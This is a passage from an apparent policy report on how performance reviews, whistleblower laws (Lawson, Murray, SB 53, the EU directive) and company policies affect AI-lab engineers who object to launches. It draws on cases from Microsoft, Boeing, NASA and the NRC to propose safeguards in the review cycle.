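Microsoft reports regularly on its Secure Future Initiative, the wider programme that includes the review requirement. In its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its most urgent security work. By April 2025, 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. In a later update, Microsoft reported that engineers' sentiment about security was nine points higher than in February 2024.

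Progress on the programme's own objectives has been slower. CIO Dive reported in April 2025 that five of the 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the other ten were in none of these groups after more than two years.

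Performance reviews may have contributed to this work, but the figures can't show how much. Microsoft assigned the 34,000 engineers within months of Nadella's instruction, before it could have paid a full year's bonuses under the new rule. The rise in sentiment is measured from before both the board's findings and Hogan's memo, so any of the changes over that period could have caused it. A writer for Practical 365, a site for people who manage Microsoft software, thought it was hard to tell from outside whether the initiative was working. The writer also noted that evaluations and pay were now "(supposed to be)" tied to security.

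In 2025, while the security question was still on its performance review form, Microsoft added Grok Code Fast 1, an xAI model, to its programming assistant GitHub Copilot. An anonymous employee complained that it went out with "a rushed security review, a coerced and unwilling engineering team", according to Warren's newsletter, reposted as Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. This is one person's description, and it doesn't establish that the model was unsafe. But if it is accurate, Microsoft made engineers launch an AI product against their will while it was reviewing all its engineers on security.

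Microsoft removed the question in November 2025. The new, shorter form asks employees about their results, how they achieved them, recent setbacks and future goals. Microsoft told staff that core priorities were "simply called goals, with at least one goal focused on security". It dropped a similar requirement on diversity. People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, describes security as the only priority still required.

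The requirement is therefore weaker than it was. Employees all still have to set a security goal, but they no longer have to answer a separate question about what they did for security. An employee can still record a warning under results or setbacks, though "setback" is an awkward heading for a concern that her manager rejected.

The goal appears to stand in 2026. In February, Nadella still named security as a core priority (*Updates in two of our core priorities*, 2026), and in July Microsoft wrote that it was "strengthening performance expectations" on security, without saying how. But the review system is changing again. In August, Chowdhury reported that Microsoft was ending its peer feedback tool while it revised its performance management (*‘Retired’: Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool*, 2026). Ending the tool could help a security engineer whose colleagues resent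 her for delaying them, but it could also leave her without written support from those who agree with her.

### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

The FAA authorises more than 1,000 Boeing employees to approve designs, witness tests and inspect work on its behalf, and their job includes refusing approval. The law requires them to do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing still pays them. A tester at an AI lab who won't approve a model is in much the same position as a Boeing engineer who won't approve a part.

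Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. According to Fortune (2024), critics in Congress said managers had put undue pressure on the employees who act for the regulator. A 2020 law ordered a review by an expert panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, analysed seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* lists the panel's 27 findings.

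Boeing had already moved these employees into an organisation separate from its design engineers and business units. The panel concluded that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the furlough ranking, which affects who loses work first when the company cuts back.

The panel also found that an engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, took part in the annual audit of her work for the regulator. After the reorganisation, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

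Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their leaders behaved differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Others told the panel that they never got a raise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. These accounts resemble the "subtle, indirect consequences" that an AI company insider described to AIWI. The panel reported no comparison of raises or furlough rankings between people who had refused approval and people who hadn't, so its findings show that there was an opportunity for retaliation and that some employees complained of it, but not how often it happened.

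The routes for reporting concerns had similar weaknesses. A manager with power over evaluations and promotions could end up investigating a safety report from his own part of the company. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. An employee might therefore have no written record of her concern if her rating later fell.

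The panel recommended a more independent process for investigations and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing company supervisors from the annual audit. Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do. The panel had expected a plan within six months, but the FAA's administrator cut that to 90 days. According to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the findings, interference with these employees was still occurring.

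According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking their completion, but completing them does not necessarily reduce retaliation. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its earlier protections worked, the company provided none.

### Boeing's bonus formula

The panel also looked at how executives' bonuses rewarded safety. In 2022, product safety was one of five parts of the operational score, which was a small part of the annual award. Product safety contributed about 5 of the 116 points the company awarded, or roughly 4%. In a $500,000 bonus based only on those 116 points, about $22,000 would have come from product safety.

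The panel also listed two earlier changes. Starting with 2019 pay, Boeing's board required its compensation committee to consult its safety committee when judging executives on safety. In 2020 the board allowed the company to take back incentive pay from executives who broke rules in a way that compromised product safety and could do serious harm, or who negligently supervised someone who did.

The 2022 weight for product safety gave executives little reason to welcome a refusal. If an engineer refused to approve a part and the resulting delivery delays cut the award by ten points, even doubling the points for product safety would restore only five.

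A larger weight would help only if Boeing counted the right things. If the measure included the number of known defects, an inspector who found more could lower the executives' bonuses. A company-wide formula also doesn't decide the engineer's own raise or her place in the furlough ranking, so her supervisor would keep the same power over her.

### Box-ticking or different priorities?

Rating everyone on safety rewards the safety work that managers can see, but it does not by itself protect someone who says a launch should stop. People disagree about how much it helps even with visible work, and the evidence from these two companies is mixed.

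Critics of such criteria expect them to turn into box-ticking, because managers who have to grade everyone will look for things that are easy to check, such as completed courses. Boeing's experience supports this concern. The company required all employees to take training on its safety management system in 2021, 2022 and 2023, but it measured only how many people finished, not what they learned. The panel found that many employees could not demonstrate knowledge of the system, its purpose or its procedures. Boeing also tied executives' long-term incentives to completing the same kind of training.

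Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says that security is a core responsibility of every employee, and supports this by reporting that more than 99% of full-time staff had completed a mandatory course. Hogan had insisted that the security priority was not "a check-the-box compliance exercise", but she modelled the process on the company's existing diversity priority. Under that priority, according to Fortune (2023), everyone set a goal each year and could meet it by taking part in learning opportunities. An employee who supported the diversity programme later called the requirement "completely insincere and performative".

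A criterion can also fade when leaders' attention moves elsewhere. In a 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft staff to choose security when it conflicted with new features. Nadella told them almost exactly the same thing in 2024. Former employees told ProPublica that product teams listened more to the response centre at first, but that its influence then waned. Harris brought his warning to the company about 15 years after Gates's memo.

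If those product managers neglected security because the company paid them for features, paying them for security should make them neglect it less. Smith and colleagues found a link between clear incentives and responsible AI practices, which is consistent with the argument that criteria change priorities.

The security work that Microsoft neglected may have been work that managers can count. The review board concluded that the 2016 signing key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys. An employee could have had a goal of retiring every signing key that was past its date, and her manager could have checked whether she met it. Microsoft reports that by July 2026 it had removed 1.4 million unused apps and protected 99.97% of user and device pairs with phishing-resistant logins. This work is useful, and a review criterion can reward it without an employee having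 to win an argument with her boss.

The two break-ins therefore call for different remedies. A security goal in every review could plausibly have prevented the 2023 intrusion, because the company already knew that the key was overdue for replacement. In the other case, Harris had found the flaw, worked out a temporary fix and told everyone he could think of, but the decision belonged to people who didn't want to make the change. "If something egregious is happening, where the hell do you go?" he asked ProPublica. He noted that Microsoft had nothing like an inspector general, and adding a question to the review form did not create one.

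## Laws and lab policies that treat a bad rating as retaliation

An engineer whose rating falls after she objects to a launch can also sue. She has to prove that her objection was protected activity, meaning a report or disclosure that the law shields from retaliation. She also has to prove that the company harmed her, and that the objection was a reason for the harm.

Suppose an engineer in California finds that a new chatbot feature sometimes recommends unsafe doses of common medicines. In March she asks the head of the launch to delay it. The company's lawyers think the launch is legal, and she has no reason to doubt them. The company launches the feature anyway. The following January, her rating is one step lower than the year before, which costs her part of her bonus. Whether a court would help her depends mostly on what she warned about and where she works.

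### Why the link is hard to prove

A bad rating can be harder to link to an employee's objection than a dismissal, which has a date and usually a stated reason. A rating comes out of several meetings, often months after the objection, and the recorded reason may be a phrase such as "needs to work better with partner teams". That could refer to the objection, to how the employee raised it or to something unrelated. The employee can't see colleagues' ratings either. If the company limits the number of high ratings, it can also argue, perhaps truthfully, that it had none left to give.

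A court can order a company to hand over the ratings of comparable colleagues, but generally only after the employer's first attempts to end the suit have failed. The judge dismissed Baig's suit against Meta before it reached that stage.

The company may also deny that a slightly lower rating counts as harm. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a case under a different state law, the California Supreme Court counted actions as harm if they were likely to materially damage someone's job performance or chances of advancement, but excluded minor slights. A rating that reduces the engineer's bonus would probably qualify, but one that changes neither her pay nor her prospects might not.

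### Lawson v. PPG

The California case that helps her most concerns Wallen Lawson, who looked after the products of PPG, a paint maker, in Lowe's home improvement stores. PPG judged him by his sales and by "market walks", in which managers shadowed him and scored things such as his rapport with staff and customers. He got the highest possible rating on the first walk, the only one his direct supervisor, Clarence Moore, did not attend. His scores then dropped sharply. He also often missed his monthly sales targets, and in spring 2017 PPG put him on a performance improvement plan.

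Lawson says that in the same spring Moore began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint in shades no customer had requested. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice, anonymously, to PPG's ethics hotline. He also told Moore that he refused to take part. Telling Moore took away some of the benefit of anonymity, but it makes it hard for PPG to argue that Moore didn't know of any objection. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but it left him in charge of Lawson and the market walks. Some months later PPG decided that Lawson had failed to meet the plan's goals. Moore and his boss recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

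There is some evidence for both sides. A man whose scheme Lawson had reported was judging his work. But Lawson's sales figures were objective, and his scores had apparently fallen before he complained.

The trial court used a three-step test that the US Supreme Court devised in 1973 for discrimination cases. The employee makes a basic case, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. Lawson failed at the last step, and PPG won without a trial.

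A federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether this was the right test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that it was not, because a 2003 state law sets a different one. The employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's action. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had reported nothing.

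Kruger explained that the older test was designed to find the one true reason for a decision, so it works badly when an employer has several. Ratings nearly always have several. Suppose 14 engineers are competing for 11 places in the top two ratings, and the engineer who objected is one of the three who miss out. A judge thinks there is a 70% chance that her objection played some part, and a 60% chance that she would have missed out anyway. (Judges don't put numbers on this; these are for illustration.) Under the older test she probably loses, because the shortage of places is a real reason and not a pretext. Under the 2003 law she wins, because her objection more likely than not played a part, and a 60% chance that she would have missed out anyway is well short of clear and convincing evidence.

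The decision settled which test applies, but not whether PPG had retaliated. An employee still has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and Kruger agreed with PPG that the employee must prove retaliatory intent.

### Murray v. UBS

Federal law requires employees to prove less about the employer's intent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Baig sued, uses the same two-part test, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that an employee does not have to prove the employer acted with retaliatory intent.

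Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. Two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business. He told his supervisor, who advised him not to alienate the desk and to write what it wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing him from his job, despite having recently given him a strong performance review. The trading desk did not accept him as a transfer, and UBS fired him.

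A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Murray had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that anyone at UBS bore him ill will. This standard covers an engineer whose manager likes her and marks her down only because her objection delayed the launch. The employer's defence depends on how it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had made no report, and company records could make that comparison possible.

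In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. Kruger had quoted almost the same definition with approval, so California law may require less proof on this point than Sarbanes-Oxley does in New York.

Murray's strong review presumably helped him by making it harder for UBS to blame his work. An engineer who got a good rating shortly before she objected has similar evidence. An engineer whose ratings were already falling, as Lawson's were, has to explain why they would not have kept falling.

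### SB 53

None of this matters if the law doesn't protect the warning, which is why the judge dismissed Baig's suit. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the AI law research group LawAI, gives the example of a model that can, with a little effort, help someone make a biological weapon. If releasing the model breaks no law, the general law doesn't protect a tester who reports the danger to the government.

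California filled part of this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bans retaliation for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also covers reports that the company has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with biological weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

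The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that this is a narrower group than in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. A safety tester is clearly covered, but an engineer on a product team who discovers that someone has switched off a safety filter may not be.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A launch that breaches the company's own framework may also breach state law, and the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports that. A tester who insists that the company follow its written release rule is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who thinks the rule is too weak.

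Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company must send whoever filed the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists further duties, including quarterly reports to officers and directors and a yearly notice to employees about their rights. The quarterly reports could matter most, because they get a warning to people above the manager who wants to launch.

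It is unclear whether any employee has used SB 53 in court. Kim probably can't rely on it against xAI, because the company dismissed him before the law took effect. The state attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports, but only from 2027. So far, outsiders can see the law's effect only in company policies. OpenAI's policy now directs staff to the attorney general's hotline, and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a protocol for reporting dangers, which it described in nearly the same words as the act.

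### The EU directive and British law

Article 19 of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to ban retaliation. Its examples of retaliation include withholding a promotion and "a negative performance assessment", so there is no need to argue about whether a bad rating is serious enough to count.

The directive also makes the link much easier to prove. Under Article 21, an employee has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. In the example of the 14 engineers, the company would have to justify its ranking, and the employee would not need to prove a 70% chance, or any particular chance, that her objection counted against her.

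The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields. As AIWI's *AI Companies* notes, it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can present a wide range of safety concerns as possible breaches. She needs only reasonable grounds to think a concern qualifies.

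The directive's protections do not seem to apply in the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the UK left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Transformer suggests, apparently mistakenly, that many of them are still valid there. But Britain's older law may suit safety dissent better. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The employer may not subject them to any "detriment" for reporting it.

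Retaliation claims can still fail. The Future of Life Institute describes a senior Google sales employee in the UK who said the company had retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual misconduct. Google later dismissed that manager for gross misconduct, but a judge rejected all three of her claims.

### The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in the US Congress would protect employees nationwide who warn of dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and a Democrat and a Republican introduced a companion bill in the House. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the bill covers a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security weaknesses that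 could let outsiders steal a model. The bill would protect reports made inside the company or to the government, but not to the press, and employees could not give up these rights by contract.

Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. By the end of that year, Transformer considered passage unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Congress had still not passed the bill.

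Illinois already applies the bill's standard. According to LawAI, the state protects every employee who in good faith discloses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer's protection can therefore depend on which of her company's offices she works in.

### The chatbot engineer under each law

Here is how the engineer who warned about unsafe doses would probably fare if she worked where each law applies.

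| Law | Does her warning count? | Does the lower rating count as harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No, because she reports no violation | Probably, since it cost her money |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | No, because she reports no fraud or securities violation | Probably |
| SB 53 | No, because unsafe doses are not one of the listed risks | Probably |
| EU directive | No, unless she reasonably believes the launch breaches EU law | Yes, explicitly |
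| British law | Probably | Probably, as a "detriment" |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Probably, if the danger is specific and substantial enough | Courts would have to decide |

In California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, her claim fails at the first step. The court would not consider why her rating fell, so the favourable test in *Lawson* doesn't help her.

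California's general law would have protected her if she had told her manager that she believed the launch broke a consumer protection law, even if she was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. This gives engineers a reason to present safety concerns as legal ones. A manager who hears that a launch is illegal will probably call a lawyer, and the discussion may shift from how often the chatbot gets doses wrong to the wording of a statute.

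A tester with a more serious finding is in a much better position. If she reports that a model gives expert help with biological weapons, SB 53 probably covers both her and the danger. She can then use the contributing-factor test, and the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that she would have received the same rating without the report.

### What five companies promise in writing

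Company policies cover more kinds of warning than the California laws do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in surveys that their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. Meta gave the same answer in 2026. These four companies' policies would therefore cover the chatbot engineer's warning. xAI's probably would not, because its late-2025 answer mentioned only violations of laws and regulations.

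OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described AI safety reports as reports of violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also covers any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers or society, and gives gaps in launch processes as an example.

The policies are less clear about ratings.

| Company | Does it name bad ratings as retaliation? | Who handles reports? | Average policy score, out of 10 |
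|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not in the policy; yes in its survey answer | Compliance, with other teams | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Apparently, in its survey answer | An internal function that can investigate on its own initiative | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, in its survey answer | The board, compliance or legal staff, and HR | 5.6 |
| Meta | Unclear; its main policy is internal | For AI risks, the governance function and two senior AI executives | 4.7 |
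| xAI | No | Compliance or legal staff | 1.0 |

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute, which compared the policies with international standards on 29 items. It gave no credit for items it had no information on, so a low score can result from secrecy as well as from a bad policy. xAI's score is based on the company's answers from late 2025.

OpenAI's policy defines retaliation as any adverse action against someone for using her rights under the policy, such as demotion or reduced responsibilities, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". In the survey, OpenAI said that retaliation can by law include negative performance reviews and reduced compensation, and that its policy covers both. This answer is consistent with the exclusion if "honest" also applies to performance management, so that a dishonest rating is still retaliation. A manager who sincerely considers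 the engineer obstructive could still argue that her lower rating was honest, although the lack of ill will was no defence in *Murray*.

The survey's list of retaliatory acts includes demotion and reduced compensation, but not a withheld promotion or a smaller stock grant, so the answers don't show whether any of the five companies forbids either of these by name. For many engineers at a lab, the stock grant is probably worth more than the bonus.

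All five companies answered that the people who handle reports can start an investigation without management's approval, even into senior managers. This helps less with safety concerns at OpenAI, where the compliance team works with experts to review whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The policy specifies that this review is not a formal investigation. The team may conclude that a launch was a business decision, which is what a product manager allegedly told Harris at Microsoft. Under Meta's planned protocol, reports will end up with people including the chief AI officer, who can stop a launch but may also want it more than anyone else.

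If a report leads to a worse rating, the engineer may have no way to enforce the company's promise. AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless their wording explicitly creates them. Most employees of US technology companies also work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI adds that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and that reporting internally may therefore increase the risk of retaliation. The figure is weak evidence of a higher risk, because most people report internally first. Three-quarters of award recipients in the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had done so, according to its 2021 report.

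None of the five companies regularly publishes what happens to reports or to the people who make them, though AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some information about how staff use its system. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a study AIWI cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Without such figures, an engineer has to judge a policy by its wording and by what she hears from colleagues. Even taking training on how to report may not be private. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had taken it.

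The Future of Life Institute also gave every company a zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. Under OpenAI's policy, the company may contact people 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but only for certain types of complaint, such as harassment or retaliation, and safety concerns are not on the list. If OpenAI did contact the chatbot engineer, and it closed its review of her March warning in mid-April, it would ask her about retaliation by the end of May, months before she received her rating in January.

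## A review cycle designed to protect dissenters

A lab that wants to hear an engineer's warnings can step in while managers are still deciding what to write in her review, whereas a lawsuit can help her only after her rating has fallen. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not published detailed rules for rating someone who has objected to a launch. The NRC, NASA and others have tried some of the measures such rules would need, but hardly anyone has tested whether those measures work.

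Suppose an engineer on a product team finds in March that a new coding assistant can delete customers' files. She asks the head of the launch to wait. After two weeks of argument the company overrules her, and the assistant launches late. Her next rating is due in January. A rule against penalizing her for the objection would not be enough. The NRC has such a rule, and its own study couldn't establish how offices made managers follow it. Each safeguard therefore needs someone responsible for carrying it out.

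| Stage | Safeguard | Who operates it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | A goal that counts reporting serious faults as success | Manager and safety team | Microsoft requires a security goal; its effect on dissent is unknown |
| Evidence | A dated record of the objection and the answer | Safety office | The NRC does this; its effect on ratings is unclear |
| Evidence | Credit for a well-argued concern, upheld or not | Two engineers from outside the launch | Only proposed |
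| Rating | A rater outside the launch chain | Manager from another product | NASA and Boeing have related arrangements, with mixed results |
| Calibration | A ban on citing dissent as poor teamwork | Chair of the meeting | The NRC has a similar rule; compliance is unclear |
| Promotion | A check on dissenters whom nobody nominated | Human resources | Only proposed |
| Dismissal | A check before the decision takes effect | Panel outside her management chain | Some nuclear plants do this; no figures on results |
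| After the cycle | Staff rate managers, with noise added to the answers | Outside survey firm | A field trial tested the noise, but on harassment |
| After the cycle | An audit of dissenters' ratings | Outside auditor | The NRC's inspector general did one, with inconclusive results |

### Goals and the written objection

The engineer and her manager agree on her goals in January, two months before she finds the fault. If her only goal is to ship the assistant in March, reporting the fault will work against it. She also needs a goal such as "report serious faults before launch and help others understand them". She can do this even if nobody agrees with her, whereas Microsoft's old question about security impact was hard to answer for someone whose warning had failed. Her manager writes the goal and the safety team approves it. The goal could still be worthless if everyone understands that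 the launch date is what matters.

When an employee objects, the safety office files her words and the company's reply, with dates. An email to the head of the launch should also count as an objection, because someone who has just found a serious fault may not think to look for a form.

Two engineers with no part in the launch then decide whether her concern was well argued. They ask whether she described a specific harm, gave evidence for it, was open about what she didn't know and proposed something the company could do, even if that was only to wait. They don't decide whether to launch. If they find that she argued it well, she gets credit in January, even though management overruled her. The credit has to be worth roughly what she expects to lose by objecting, or it won't affect whether she objects.

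These two engineers should reach their verdict within a couple of weeks, before anyone knows how the launch turned out. If she estimated a 5% chance of a disaster and was right, the launch will still go well 19 times out of 20, and by January she will usually seem to have panicked over nothing.

The weak point is that the judges work for the same company and own its stock, so they may find it easier to credit a concern that embarrasses nobody. The NRC study suggested an annual award to show that the agency valued an environment where people raise concerns, but a prize would have a similar problem. Very few people would win it, and they would probably be people everyone now agrees with, so the engineer who lost the argument in March needs something more routine.

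### A rater outside the launch chain

The head of the launch should not propose the dissenter's rating, and neither should anyone who reports to him or whose bonus depends on the launch date. If that rules out her own manager, a manager from another product can propose the rating. Her own manager still describes her ordinary work, since he knows it best.

An outside rater who relies on that description alone adds very little, because the annoyance behind it still influences the rating. He should read her work and her colleagues' original comments, not a summary. Boeing's reorganisation suggests that it is easier to change the name on the form than to change who really supervises someone.

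### NASA's technical authority

NASA went further and gave some of its engineers a separate chain of command. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its seven crew members. Foam had struck the wing at launch, and engineers who feared serious damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided against getting them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had not spoken up, and so had not provided the checks and balances that were their job.

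The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* called for an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers of them. In rough outline, NASA's version has a project manager run the schedule and budget while engineers and safety specialists oversee the technical standards and report to headquarters through a chain outside the project. Their funding also comes from outside the project, so the manager can't cut it when they refuse a request. The manager needs their agreement to accept a safety risk. If they can't agree, both sides can take the dispute up their own chains, as far as the head of the agency.

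A lab could copy this by paying the safety engineers assigned to a launch from a budget that the product organisation doesn't control, and requiring their agreement before anyone waives a release rule. The engineer who found the deleted files would still have to convince one of these safety engineers, but that person's budget and boss would not depend on the launch.

The evidence on how well NASA's arrangement works is mixed, and the best recent test is the flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. In June 2024, five of its thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA and Boeing argued for months about how to bring them home. An investigation team later found a failure to act on engineering concerns and a reluctance to challenge Boeing, partly because NASA officials feared the company might abandon the programme. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes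 officials who described yelling in meetings, including one who said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams".

A technical authority exists largely to provide such a path. The official may have meant disputes between NASA and Boeing, which NASA's chain of command can't settle on its own. But the agency's own judgement also suffered. When NASA released the report in February 2026, the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said that the aim of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Aerospace America summarises the finding more bluntly, saying that this aim had at times overridden technical concerns. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees many of the difficulties that he and his colleagues found when they studied *Columbia*, where technical experts struggled to express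 dissent and share bad news.

Still, the cautious side prevailed on the most important decision. NASA sent the capsule home empty in September 2024, which was awkward for Boeing and for the two-company plan, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March. The capsule landed safely, so the landing gave no evidence that the people who had worried were right. NASA did not formally classify the flight as a serious mishap until about 20 months after launch. An engineer who had warned about the thrusters and was rated once a year would have had at least one rating before then, which is another reason to judge a concern by what the person who raised it knew at the time.

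Separate authority also needs enough people to exercise it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that NASA's safety advisory panel listed four principles for technical authority in its 2025 report: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel doubted that NASA could keep meeting them. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts were about to leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960. A lab would have much the same problem if it gave its safety engineers a veto but had only three people to review 40 launches. It would also have a conflict of interest that NASA doesn't, because the safety engineers' own stock would rise when a model ships, even if their budget were separate.

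The Starliner findings are about whether managers act on an engineer's objection, and none of them addresses performance ratings. Managers can fail to act on an objection and still give the engineer who raised it a good appraisal.

### Calibration

The engineer doesn't attend the calibration meeting, but its chair can protect her by enforcing a ban on citing dissent as poor teamwork. A manager must not lower her rating because she disagreed, persisted, took her concern to someone more senior or caused a delay. He may still lower it if she insulted a colleague or hid test results, because those would count against anyone.

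A practical test is to remove the objection from the criticism and see whether any complaint remains. "She held up the launch and upset the product team" describes only the effects of the objection, so nothing remains. If the criticism is "She called the product lead an idiot in two meetings," the insult remains, and the chair should then ask how other people who did the same were treated. Some cases will still be hard, such as the question Baig was reprimanded for asking at WhatsApp.

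The ban will mostly catch careless managers. A manager who knows the rule can say that a dissenter lacks judgement or isn't yet working at a senior level, and nobody will be able to prove that he was referring to her dissent. Limits on high ratings make this easier. The chair could ask for a specific example whenever a manager uses such a phrase about any employee, since asking only about dissenters would reveal who they are to everyone in the room.

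### Promotion and dismissal

A manager can also hold the engineer back by never nominating her for promotion. Human resources could list everyone who objected in the past two years and was eligible but not nominated, then ask their managers why. Some managers will have good reasons, but all of them would have to explain the decision.

The lab could also credit her colleagues for work when they finish it rather than when it launches. Then her two-week delay would not keep anyone from being promoted that spring. This is only a proposal, and it has a drawback. Companies that reward launches usually do so because finished work that customers never use isn't worth much.

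Before a dissenter's low rating, improvement plan or dismissal takes effect, a panel outside her management chain should examine it, much as executive review boards do at some nuclear plants. The NRC study proposed that supervisors first go through a checklist for signs of retaliation and consult a panel if they found any. In one of its invented cases, a supervisor wants to cancel training for an employee who keeps expressing a differing view. The panel approves because the budget really has shrunk, but it advises him to explain the reason to her and announce all similar cancellations at the next staff meeting, since colleagues might otherwise think she is being punished. A lab's panel could give similar advice when a dissenter's stock grant shrinks along with everyone else's.

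The check has to cover misconduct cases too. OpenAI accused the safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of a breach of trust, so a panel that reviewed only low ratings would not have seen their cases. If the alleged misconduct is urgent, the company can cut off an employee's access the same day and keep paying them until the panel has finished.

An advisory panel can't do much if the chief executive wants to fire the engineer. A lab could have the panel report to independent directors and let it delay a dismissal until the directors have read its opinion. Even then, executives usually influence much of what directors hear.

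### Upward ratings and noisy reports

The safeguards so far protect the engineer from her managers' decisions. A lab could also reward managers for handling her dissent well, and have staff rate them on it. Workplace safety guidance from OSHA, which the NRC study cites, recommends including measures against retaliation in managers' performance standards. Useful questions would cover a manager's conduct, such as whether the manager passed on the last problem someone raised, rather than how many concerns the team filed.

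In a team of eight, though, an engineer may fear that her manager will guess who complained. Economists have proposed addressing this by deliberately making the reports less accurate.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) models a boss, a manager who may be misbehaving and an employee who sees what he does. If the boss investigates only after a complaint, the manager can threaten to make the employee's life miserable if an investigator ever appears. If the threat works, she keeps quiet, no investigator comes and he never has to carry it out. If the boss also investigates at random, an investigator may come even though the employee said nothing, and the manager then has to either punish someone who obeyed him or let the threat lapse. He also learns less from the visit about whether she complained. The boss therefore has to make investigations depend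 less closely on complaints, or employees will stop complaining.

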